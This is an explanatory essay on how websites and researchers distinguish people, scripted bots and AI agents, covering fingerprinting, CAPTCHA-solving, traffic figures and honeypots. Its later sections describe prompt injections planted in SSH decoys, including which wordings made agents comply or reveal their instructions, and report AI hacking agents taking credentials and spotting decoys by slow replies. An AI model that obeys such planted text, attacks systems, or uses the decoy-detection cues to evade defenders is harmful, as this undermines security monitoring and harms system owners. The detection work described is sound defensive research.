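# Telling Scripts, Human-Run Accounts and Autonomous AI Agents Apart Online

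## Scripts, people and AI agents as a website sees them

A website has three broad kinds of visitor: people, scripted bots and AI agents. Scripted bots are programs that act online by rules their programmers fixed in advance, such as a crawler that copies pages for a search engine. AI agents, the newest kind, are software in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) interprets what it encounters and chooses the next action towards a goal. Website owners want to tell these visitors apart because, for example, a shop may welcome an agent that a customer has sent but want to keep out a script that hoards its stock.

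A script written last year, a woman using her laptop, and an AI agent whose user asked it for a cheap Friday flight could all complete the same booking form on a travel site. All three bookings would be valid, and their contents could be identical apart from the passenger's name.

### What reaches the server

Every request arrives from a network address, which shows roughly what sort of network the visitor is on. The script probably runs on a rented machine in a data centre, the laptop is on a home connection, and the agent could be on either. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works in a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company DataDome showing that 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure.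 *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study that recorded seven agents and 56 students on a purpose-built website, points out that other agents run inside the user's own browser and so share the user's home address.

Along with its address, a client sends request headers, which are short lines of text about itself. One of them, the user-agent string, names the browser (the term has nothing to do with AI agents). A simple script's string names the script's own software unless its author replaces it with Chrome's, which takes one line of code. Many AI agents drive a Chromium-based browser, so they send that browser's usual string. The exchange that sets up encryption also differs slightly between client programs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines traces of that exchange with headers, timing and behaviour in the browser into a fingerprint, a set of traits by which a server recognises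 a kind of client.

If the visitor's software runs JavaScript, the page's code can also report screen size, time zone, plug-ins, and a stream of events as the visitor moves about. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes such a system at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web. The system collects pointer movements, typing rhythm (but not which keys are pressed), changes of focus between fields, and whether the page is visible. It also checks these signals against each other, since typing should occur only while a text field has the focus.

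The traces the booking script leaves in this record depend on how its author built it. A script that sends bare requests runs none of the page's code, so the record stays empty. A script that uses browser automation, software such as Playwright that controls a real web browser, produces browser traits and events as a person's browser does, although the events may look odd. In one example from Elmore and Wolters, the automated pointer moves in perfectly straight lines at a constant speed. A person moves the pointer in arcs, overshoots and corrects the movement.

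The agent repeatedly sends the state of the browser, as page code or an annotated screenshot, to the language model, which outputs a command that a tool, often Playwright itself, carries out. To the server, this appears as an action, a pause while the model computes, and another action. Wang and colleagues saw some agents paste their text in one go while others typed it key by key, and some jumped straight to a button with no continuous pointer movement. Most tasks took the agents less than three minutes, though one agent needed up to ten for a flight-booking form much like this one. No single sign of this kind is reliable, because a person with a password manager fills three boxes in an instant and someone who navigates by keyboard never moves the pointer.

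A website's server receives a visitor's requests but not the computation behind them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) treats this as the basic constraint on any attempt to verify that a visitor is an agent, because the service has to infer from the interactions it observes whether a language model took part. The route of access isn't enough to tell, since agents can use nearly all the routes that people and scripts use, and a script can go through a tool built for agents to pass as one. The visitor's purpose is even harder to infer. The same agent on the same home connection can book one seat for a traveller or the first of forty for a tout, and that first booking leaves the same traces in both cases.

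### Human or bot

For decades most sites checked only whether a visitor was a human or a bot. They did so because a person has to spend time and attention on every form, whereas a script can repeat a submission thousands of times with almost no effort. Evidence of a person was therefore also evidence against large-scale abuse. The best-known test is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for the programs of the day, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the squares that contain traffic lights. The site admits whoever solves it. Other systems work in the background. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare's system marks a request as definitely automated when it matches a proven fingerprint of a bot, and as likely automated when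 a statistical model predicts that it is.

CAPTCHAs rely on people being better than software at certain puzzles, and that advantage has shrunk more for some puzzles than for others. In *COGNITION* (2025), language models that accept images solved an average of 42.3% of the puzzles on the first try. They selected objects reliably but did poorly at counting, ordering and locating things precisely. *HLL* (2026) tested eight leading agents on interactive puzzles and also found large differences between puzzle types. The agents did worse when they had to show a valid trail of actions as well as the right answer. Both tests predate the models of late 2026. Some puzzles may well still stop some agents, but a site owner can't count on any given puzzle to keep doing so.

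A harder puzzle would not fix the problem with sorting visitors into only humans and bots. An agent uses a real browser, so it often lacks the technical traits that exposed simpler bots. It also reads the page, so if the travel site moves its calendar and renames the button, the agent adapts to the new layout, while a script that fills "the third box" breaks. Customers often send agents to a site, so not being human is a poor reason to turn one away. A detector with only two labels must put agents under one of them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two such detectors labelled 39.1% and 34.5% of agent sessions as human.

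Lee and Elmore report sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, so neither label fits the whole visit. For example, a shopper may browse and then leave the checkout to an AI assistant. A CAPTCHA that the shopper solved on arrival doesn't show who is acting ten minutes later.

### How much of the traffic

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time. Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests by the company's count, according to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) specifies that this figure covers only requests for HTML content, the files that hold a page's text and structure. Across all types of request, bots accounted for 34.8% in the same month and 35.5% in the third quarter, according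 to Cloudflare data compiled in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Much of the difference probably arises because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and other files along with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the HTML.

"Bot" in these figures means any automated client, whether it indexes pages for a search engine, gathers training data for AI companies or books flights. Prince attributed the crossover to the growth of agentic traffic. Rynne Whitnah of IBM was skeptical, suggesting in the company's *The web's top user?* that the ratio largely captures long-established kinds of scrapers and indexers, and that cached copies of pages reduce the human count. Thales, another security company, puts bots at 53% and dates the crossover to 2023. No company sees the whole web, and Osmonbekov found no standard way to measure it.

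Agents that operate a browser make up a very small share of website visitors. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days ending on 28 November 2026 and classed 0.2% as AI agents and 44% as bots. The count covers only the sites of a few dozen customers, and only visitors whose software ran JavaScript. The 0.2% therefore excludes assistants that answer someone's question by fetching a page without opening a browser.

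DataDome uses "AI agent" far more broadly and counted nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026. About half came from two Meta crawlers, which collect pages and do not fill in forms for anyone. Agent-controlled browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, Pogorelec reports, which is well under 1% of the quarter's monthly average. But HUMAN Security, whose customers include large retail and travel sites, recorded 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, adds that 85% of October's agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout.

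All these numbers come from companies that sell bot detection or protection. These companies benefit from large figures, and even an honest count will tend to be high, because sites that already have a bot problem are more likely to buy protection. Packer raises this sampling problem with both Cloudflare's data and the data behind the 0.2% figure. The 0.2% figure at least runs against Packer's interest, because Packer sells a service that detects agents and found hardly any.

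### False alarms

Each count comes from a detector, which can miss an agent or wrongly flag a person as one. The second error is called a false positive. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose that 100,000 visitors come to the travel site and 200 of them are agents, which is Packer's rate. A detector flags 180 of the 200 agents, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800 visitors, which makes 998 false positives. Of its 1,178 flags, 180 are correct, so its precision is 15%. An owner who blocked every flagged visitor would turn away more than five other visitors for each agent. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, about 100 false positives would remain and precision would rise to 64%, with recall still at 90%.

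Rare things are hard to count for the same reason. If a detector wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand as an agent and reports that 0.2% of visitors are agents, about half of the visitors it flagged are not agents. In a laboratory test where a third or a half of the sessions come from agents, even a mediocre detector can show high precision, but that precision will not carry over to a site where one visitor in 500 is an agent.

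### Three questions instead of one

Even an error-free detector would only sort visitors into the classes its makers chose. "Human or bot" combines three questions: how the actor reacts to what it encounters and how soon, whether someone fixed its steps in advance, and whether a person is involved while it acts. Computer scientists have formally defined some of these properties, but ordinary cases are enough to show that the answers vary independently.

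| Actor | Reacts promptly to events? | Steps fixed in advance? | Person involved while it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that submits the same form every night | No | Yes | No |
| Script that changes a shop's price when a rival does | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support worker who pastes set replies into a chat | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| AI agent that a timer wakes every four hours | No | No | No |
| AI agent that answers messages as they arrive | Yes | No | No |
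| AI agent that books a flight while its user approves each step | Yes | No | Yes |

The pricing script and the agent that answers messages are both fast and run unattended, so you can't tell from their speed which one uses a language model. The agent on a timer chooses every step itself, though it may take hours to notice a message, longer than most people would. The support worker's messages look automatic because the wording never changes, but a person decides when to send each one.

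The evidence for the three answers also varies in quality. A server can measure reaction times directly, and it can test roughly for fixed steps by changing the page and recording what the visitor does next. Human involvement leaves the least evidence, because a user who approves a booking does so in the agent's own app, and the travel site receives only the click that follows. The site would receive the same click if the operator (the person or organisation that set the agent up and can redirect or stop it) had forgotten that it was running.

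## What makes a program reactive, programmed or autonomous

Computer scientists were disputing which programs count as agents long before language models existed, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the term still has no standard definition. The paper quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's definition of them as systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that reorders printer paper on the first of every month arguably fits OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because no language model directs it.

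### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions from the early years of software agents. Some were too broad to exclude any program. Russell and Norvig's textbook, for example, defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Every program fits this definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting. Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that could exclude an ordinary program, and theirs has five requirements.

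An autonomous agent must be part of an environment, such as a room, a file system or a network. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on that environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. An agent must sense its environment and act on it over time, without needing anyone to supply its input or use its output. It must act "in pursuit of its own agenda", which can include goals designed in by a programmer as well as an animal's evolved drives. Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

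A thermostat meets all of these requirements. It reads the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, keeps doing so all winter, and changes its own next reading by heating the room. Franklin and Graesser accept this result as a risk of having any definition. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change what it reads the next time, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as a person types might pass. Both spell checkers do the same job, perhaps with the same dictionary, so neither the task nor its difficulty decides whether a program is an agent.

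Franklin and Graesser then list properties for sorting agents into kinds. They hold that every agent is reactive (it responds to changes in good time), autonomous (it controls its own actions), goal-oriented (it does more than respond to its environment) and temporally continuous (it keeps running). An agent may also communicate, learn, move between machines, have a believable personality ("character"), or be flexible, which they define as having actions that are not scripted.

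Flexibility is optional on this list, so a fully scripted program can still be an autonomous agent in the 1996 sense. The script that changes a shop's price whenever a rival changes its own would qualify, since the rival may respond to the new price, which changes what the script reads next. This definition doesn't help a website owner tell whether a language model is choosing a visitor's steps.

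The thermostat also fits the list badly, because the list requires an agent to do more than respond to its environment, and a thermostat only responds to the room. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) agree that a thermostat and a background program that shows an icon when email arrives are both autonomous systems within an environment, but they exclude them by reserving "agent" for systems capable of flexible action. In their account, a flexible system responds in good time, takes the initiative when an opportunity arises, and interacts with other agents or people where that helps.

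### Two meanings of "reactive"

Brustoloni, whose definition is one of ten that Franklin and Graesser collected, requires every agent to be reactive, meaning that it can respond "in a timely fashion" to events whose timing it does not control. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, requires the same of an intelligent agent and explains that a timely response is one that comes soon enough to be useful. How soon that is depends on the event. A response that takes four hours is prompt in a forum thread about gardening but too late for a bid in the last minute of an auction.

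Later in the same chapter, Wooldridge uses "purely reactive" to describe an agent's design. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of available actions. An agent in general is a function S* → A, from sequences of states to actions, so its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A purely reactive agent is a function S → A, so its choice depends only on the present state. A login script whose only rule is to enter the stored password whenever a login box appears is purely reactive. If the password is wrong, the script will keep entering it forever, because nothing in its input records the earlier failures. Adding a counter that stops it after three attempts would make its behaviour depend on history, so it would no longer be purely reactive.

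The opposite of this design is a deliberative agent, which keeps a model of the world and reasons about what to do. Jennings and colleagues describe the classic version from the 1970s, which had a symbolic description of the environment, a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and an algorithm that searched for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. The search could take so long that a plan that was excellent for the world as it stood at the start came too late to be useful. David Chapman also proved that planning from first principles is in many circumstances undecidable, so no procedure can settle every case.

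The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded by leaving out the symbolic model. His robots ran layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, and each layer turned sensor readings more or less directly into action. Jennings and colleagues call the results impressive but add that these robots act on a short-term view and that it is hard to see how they could learn from experience. By the early 1990s many researchers were building hybrids, with a fast reactive layer at the bottom and planning above it.

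Engineers adopted purely reactive designs to get timely responses, which probably explains why people confuse the two meanings. But neither implies the other. A script that checks the stock at midnight and orders more if fewer than ten boxes remain is purely reactive in design, but it may respond to a shortage almost a day late. A chess program searches many moves ahead and can still answer within a second.

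An AI agent is usually not purely reactive. Its language model typically receives a record of the session so far along with the current page, so its next action can depend on what it has already tried, and it can write and revise a plan. It doesn't need the database of logical formulas that the old planners used, so it is deliberative only in a looser sense. Like those planners, it may finish computing too late to act, for example after the last cheap seat on a flight has sold.

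### How much the programmer decided

"Programmed" is a matter of degree. The least free program sends the same requests in the same order whatever the page contains. A program with slightly more freedom applies fixed rules to varied input. The pricing script behaves differently every day because the rival's prices change, but its author wrote every branch. An agent asked to find a cheap Friday flight has a fixed goal but chooses the steps itself, including steps that nobody foresaw. The freest system would also choose its goal.

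Freely choosing steps is hard to distinguish from choosing a goal. Suppose an owner tells an agent to look after the household's money, and it cancels a gym membership. Cancelling the membership is both a goal the agent chose and a step towards the goal the owner set. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the agent's behaviour looks self-directed, even if the software hasn't changed.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-level scale of how much control a machine-learned model has over the course a program takes.

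| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Nearest degree of programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Every step | Fixed actions or fixed rules |
| Router | Which prepared branch runs | What each branch does | Fixed rules |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What is to be done | Between fixed rules and free steps |
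| Multi-step agent | The next step, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Fixed goal, free steps |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Almost nothing once it starts | Fixed goal, free steps |

The two scales differ at both ends. The five levels exclude any program without a model, however elaborate its rules. At the top, the sample code that Mitchell and colleagues give for a fully autonomous agent takes a user's request, writes a program to meet it and runs that program. The system isn't limited to a prepared set of functions, but its goal still comes from the user. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building such systems because, in their analysis, the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, even if the system doesn't choose its own goals.

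*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. Neither of the previous scales measures whether a person is involved while the software runs. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (An "operator" here directs the work as it happens, and need not be the person or organisation that set the agent up.) The paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy than one that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. A developer can therefore make a very capable agent less autonomous by requiring it to ask for feedback.

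Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to rate the risk of agents that companies build in-house. It traces the roles back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea equipment, and compares the roles with the levels now used for self-driving cars.

### Four hard cases

A trading bot buys a share when its price falls 2% below the average of the past hour and sells when it rises 2% above. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, it is an autonomous agent because it works inside a market, keeps running, follows an agenda its programmer gave it, and affects what it will read next, even if that is only its own balance and open orders. Jennings and colleagues would probably not call it one, because it takes no initiative beyond its rule and cooperates with nobody. The bot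 responds in milliseconds, but it is purely reactive only if its choice depends on nothing but the current input. That is true if the exchange sends the average along with the price. If the bot instead stores an hour of prices to compute the average, its choice depends on history. Its orders could be identical in both versions. Because no language model is involved, it is a fairly simple scripted bot in current usage.

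A script might start at seven every morning, collect the day's headlines, send them to a language model once with a request for a short comment, and post the result. The script's author fixed every step, and the model supplies only the words, though readers who see fresh, apt text each day may suppose that something is deciding what to do. Mitchell and colleagues would call this a simple processor. A test for language-model participation would detect the model but would not show who chose the steps.

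Franklin and Graesser considered a similar case thirty years ago. While discussing IBM's definition of an agent, they asked about the payroll program: "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?" They didn't answer, but their own definition suggests that a timer isn't enough, because the program's output still doesn't affect its next input. The posting script could meet this feedback requirement with a small change. If it also sent the model yesterday's replies, its posts would affect what it reads, though its steps would be as fixed as before.

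An agent with a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals to check for something to do, is the reverse of the posting script, because the programmer fixed when it acts but left open what it does. It might wake every four hours, read its messages and its own notes, and decide whether to answer someone, research a question or do nothing. The regular timing also leaves traces in an account's activity. Nothing runs between wakings, so the agent lacks Franklin and Graesser's property of being a continuously running process. On a strict reading, it stops and waits to be called again, just as the payroll program does. That reading seems too strict, because the notes carry unfinished business from one waking to the next, and a message the agent sends on Monday affects what it finds on Tuesday. The definition itself requires only action over time, which this agent satisfies. The agent is reactive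 enough for slow correspondence but too slow to be useful in a flash sale.

The last case is an agent whose owner approves every step. It reads the page, proposes to click "Continue", and waits. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it is still a multi-step agent because the model chooses the next step. On Feng and colleagues' scale, its autonomy is low. As at their first level, the agent takes no action until the user agrees, although at that level the user also does the long-term planning, which this owner leaves to the agent. At their fourth level, where the user is an "approver", the agent asks only in specified risky situations. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous".

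Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the autonomous agent here is, strictly and somewhat oddly, the owner and the software together, because the software needs a person to act on its proposals before they have any effect. How much the owner contributes depends on how carefully they review those proposals. An owner who reads each one and refuses one in ten is deciding what the account does, while an owner who has pressed "Allow" two hundred times without looking is closer to an observer, even if the settings require approval.

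### Can a rule table pass for an agent?

All four cases assumed that someone could look inside the program. A website can't, and an old argument holds that outward behaviour could never settle the matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent, because of how they processed information inside. Block imagined a machine in which someone has stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine answers each remark by finding a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and reading out the next line. It converses as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies.

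Wooldridge's notation shows how general the difficulty is. An agent's behaviour is a function from histories to actions, which can in principle be written out as a table if the histories are finite in number and length. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent with respect to an environment if they produce the same set of possible histories there. A server has even less evidence than that set, since it records only the one history that occurred on each visit.

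The usual reply is that the store of memorised responses would have to be too large. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and sending information, that a machine with memorised answers could keep up a test conversation for at most a few seconds. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) made a related point against robots that look up their next action in a table. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can meet 2ⁿ situations, and its table needs an entry for each, so twenty sensors require about a million entries and forty require about a trillion.

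Ginsberg's counting argument suggests that a circuit usually can't compress the table. With *a* possible actions, there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ different tables. The number of different circuits with *g* logic gates is at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ, which is far smaller unless *g* grows exponentially with *n*. Most tables therefore have no compact circuit, even when the only decision is whether to act. Ginsberg's example was a robot stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 362,880 possible situations.

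But "most tables" includes a huge number that no one would want. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to Ginsberg, describes a reactive system that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Ginsberg had already conceded that a small circuit could be enough if the sensors reported something close to the right action, and had complained that an earlier solution to the same problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. Many websites provide sensors of this kind. For example, when a form's code labels its boxes "email" and "departure date", a script has much less to work out.

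So the giant table is impossible, but a short script that behaves like an agent for one visit may be quite easy to write. Block's example of a simple imitation is Weizenbaum's program that posed as a psychiatrist. In about two hundred lines of code, it picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. It fooled people in short conversations but rarely lasted long against anyone who set out to probe it. This kind of imitation is a more practical worry for a website than the giant table, because most visits are short and few involve any probing.

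### What probabilities can add

Certainty about the inside of a program is out of reach, then, but evidence can still favour one explanation over another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A "device" maps inputs to outputs by some rule. An "agent" pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes. For each kind they average over many possible rules or goals and compute how probable the observed actions would be. Write D for that probability under the device explanation and G for it under the agent explanation. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

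P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D).

They tested this on a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front and their own last move, and the agents could have only one of the balloons as their goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The odds for an agent were even higher, roughly 98,000 to one, when the triangle took a clumsy 66-step route to the blue balloon where 36 steps would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction rule accounted for getting there. Neither explanation fitted a hundred random moves well, but the device explanation had a 92% probability.

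Whether something counts as an agent or a device depends on which explanations are compared. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, a device model explained its movement better than an agent model with a single permanent goal. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent's goal to change, the agent model explained the movement much better than the device model. The thermostat sits on the boundary because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of the same behaviour.

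A giant table that moved exactly like a goal-seeking agent would produce the same G and D and receive the same verdict, so the calculation doesn't refute Block. The method measures which description accounts for the behaviour better, and a description can fit the behaviour well without matching the mechanism. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that this approach assumes no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds.

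A website owner has an easier problem than Block's, because the owner only has to tell agents from scripts that somebody could practically write. Suppose the travel site renames its buttons for one visit, and suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI agent copes 90% of the time and a script 5%. An agent is then 18 times as likely as a script to cope. But Packer counted 220 bots for every AI agent, so an automated visitor that copes once has only about an 8% chance of being an agent. That chance rises to 60% after two independent successes and 96% after three.

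The assumption that the trials are independent is the weak point here. If the script's author expected renamed buttons and wrote code to handle them, the script will cope every time, so the second and third trials add almost nothing and the probability stays near 8%. Ginsberg accepted that a designer can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and argued only that nobody can plan for every one. The informative changes are therefore those a script's author had no reason to expect, and they should differ in kind from one another. Even these changes can't distinguish an AI agent from a script that follows fixed rules and calls a language model only when a page doesn't match them, because the model then chooses the next click.

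## Decoy servers that time their attackers' replies

Few script authors would prepare for a server that sends messages addressed to a language model. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used such messages to look for AI agents among hackers. At Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, they set up a honeypot, a decoy server that attracts attackers and records what they do. It posed as a badly protected machine that accepted logins over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant computer. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in, so every visitor was suspect, and the researchers had to work out which were AI agents.

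Reworr and Volkov started from Cowrie, a program that imitates an SSH server. They gave it a vulnerable software version and changed the default user names and outputs to make it more convincing. The decoy ran at ten network addresses in several countries, some with domain names that sounded like government or defence sites. It was listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for machines exposed to the internet, which hackers use to find targets.

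They then planted a request for a particular reply, addressed to a language model, in the login message, the output of common commands and some of the files. This is called a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model is processing that the model may treat as an instruction. An ordinary script receives the same text but has no rule for it. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026), which introduces another honeypot of this kind, gives the example of a scraper that extracts the links from a well-written English paragraph and moves on.

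Before opening the server to the public, Reworr and Volkov tested several wordings on agents they had built. Blunt orders to drop all earlier instructions worked less well than a message framed as important and relevant to the task. The agents were also less likely to reveal their own instructions than to perform a small extra action. The researchers therefore set the honeypot to request the action first, and to request the instructions only if the visitor complied.

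### The text test and the speed test

People can read planted text too, and a curious hacker might type the requested reply. The honeypot therefore also measured the delay between the server's message and the visitor's next action. In the preliminary tests, agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type.

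The method makes two assumptions: scripts can't answer a request in ordinary language, and people can't answer as quickly as language models. If both hold, the two tests sort visitors like this:

| | Replies within about 1.7 seconds | Replies more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the planted text | Confirmed AI agent | Potential AI agent, but perhaps a person |
| Does not follow it | Scripted bot | Person, or a slow script |

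Reworr and Volkov count every visitor in the top row as a "potential" agent and reserve "confirmed" for those that pass both tests. The bottom row contains scripts and people, but also any agent that reads the text and carries on with its task. The honeypot cannot count the agents it misses this way.

### Eight detections

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, gives a slightly lower total of 7,584,034 attempts, of which seven passed only the text test and one passed both.

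In one of the two sessions the paper describes, the visitor followed the planted message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its instructions when prompted. In the other, the visitor also followed the message, but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the second visitor was more likely a person who happened to comply, but said it could have been a slow agent.

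The fast session only narrowly passed the timing test. The post says that agents often reply in under about 1.5 seconds and gives a mean of 1.6 seconds for what appears to be the same session. A strict 1.5-second limit would have excluded the only confirmed agent. Both numbers are approximate, so they hardly contradict each other, but the difference between "confirmed" and "potential" was only one or two tenths of a second. Data can take that long to cross an ocean and back, and the server's measured reply times include this delay.

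### Why speed alone cannot pick out an agent

Reworr and Volkov also timed the bots that attacked the public honeypot, and most of them replied within 1.7 seconds too. One would expect this of a script, which doesn't have to interpret anything before it sends its next line.

If "most" means only just over half, and nearly all the attempts came from bots, the speed test alone would flag more than four million attempts. Even if all eight possible agents were real and fast, they would make up at most two in a million of those flags.

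As with the travel site's detector, false alarms far outnumber the few real agents. A fast reply is decent evidence that a visitor is not a person at a keyboard, but very weak evidence that it is a language model. The speed test is therefore useful only for visitors that have already followed the text, when the remaining question is whether they are people.

### One false alarm per million

Eight detections in 8,130,731 attempts is about one in a million, so even a tiny rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that no AI agent ever visited the honeypot and that the text test wrongly flagged one attempt in a million. The expected number of detections would be

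8,130,731 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 8.1.

If the errors were independent, even a test that errs once in a million would produce eight or more false detections more than half the time, so mistakes alone could explain the whole result. The imagined detector on the travel site, which wrongly flagged one visitor in a hundred, erred ten thousand times as often.

The text test's false-alarm rate was probably below two per million, because at that rate about sixteen false alarms would be expected, with only a 2% chance of eight or fewer. At 0.5 per million, about four of the eight detections would be mistakes, and at 0.1 per million, about one. The data are consistent with any number of agents from zero to eight.

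A false alarm here would most likely be a person who read the text and obeyed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one attempt in 10,000 came from someone at a keyboard, or about 813 people, and that 1% of them typed the reply to see what would happen. They alone would produce about eight detections. Nobody has published either figure for this honeypot, and *Hunting for AI Hackers* lists accuracy, precision and recall as still to be measured.

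The speed test addresses this error, since someone who stops to read a strange message will rarely answer it within 1.7 seconds. The session that passed both tests is therefore much better evidence than the other seven. But it is only one session, and a combined error rate of one in eight million would explain it.

### Slower models

The 1.7-second figure comes from agents built on a 2024 model that answered without first reasoning at length. *Honeyval* (2026) timed newer models as they wrote replies for decoy websites. Even the fastest, from Google's Gemini Flash line, took more than three seconds, and OpenAI's small GPT 5.4 Nano had a median of 4.3 seconds. These delays are only a rough guide to how long an attacking agent would take, because writing a web server's reply is a different task from choosing an attacker's next command.

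Recordings of attacking agents support the same conclusion, however. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes a timed record of the model Kimi-K3 attacking a decoy in their laboratory. Most of its requests came roughly three to nine seconds apart. The agent spent some of that time writing paragraphs the decoy required, but it still took about four seconds when it only resent an old paragraph with a place name changed. The 1.7-second rule could class it at most as a "potential" agent, in the same cell as a person.

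Raising the limit to ten seconds would include most of these replies but also many people, since Reworr and Volkov's testers needed only several seconds. The speed test worked because agents were clearly faster than people, and slower models have removed much of that difference.

An agent's timing can also be very uneven. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that a visitor to a decoy run by Amazon's cloud business took 94 actions, averaging about eight seconds each. But it chose the tool that returned cloud credentials only 348 milliseconds after receiving the tools' descriptions. Every model in *Honeyval* was far slower, so either this model was unusually fast or ordinary code made the choice.

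Pasquini and colleagues recorded something similar when an agent running Grok-4.6 gave a decoy its true name and four other names within 0.4 seconds. The agent had probably written a few lines of code that sent all five names together. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts will reply with a script's timing while they run.

In *Honeyval*, the hacking agents also repeatedly cited slow replies and timeouts in their logs as evidence that a website was a decoy run by a language model.

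### People with chatbots, and agents that wait

A hacker can copy the server's output into a chatbot and type back whatever it suggests. The hacker may well pass the text test, because a language model has read the planted text, but the copying slows the replies. The honeypot would record a potential AI agent, although a person decided on every command. An agent whose owner approves each command before it runs would leave much the same record.

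Reworr and Volkov's slow session therefore has at least four possible explanations: a curious person, a person with a chatbot, an agent under close supervision, or a slow agent working alone. Gaps of more than 10 seconds fit all four. Reworr and Volkov say their method is meant to detect autonomous attackers and does not cover AI-assisted ones, but the text test can't distinguish between the two. It detects that someone or something understood the text, but not who chose the next action.

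An attacker can also add delays on purpose. *Hunting for AI Hackers* argues that this would make mass hacking less efficient, because each target would take longer, and that the slowed agents would still appear on the dashboard as potential agents. The dashboard argument holds as long as the agents follow the text. The efficiency argument is weaker, because an attacker can run many sessions at once and waiting uses almost no computing power.

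### Agents that see through planted text

*Hunting for AI Hackers* predicted that the planted text would need regular updates. But it argued for optimism on the grounds that a honeypot only has to make a model do something distinctive, which should be easier than making it do something harmful.

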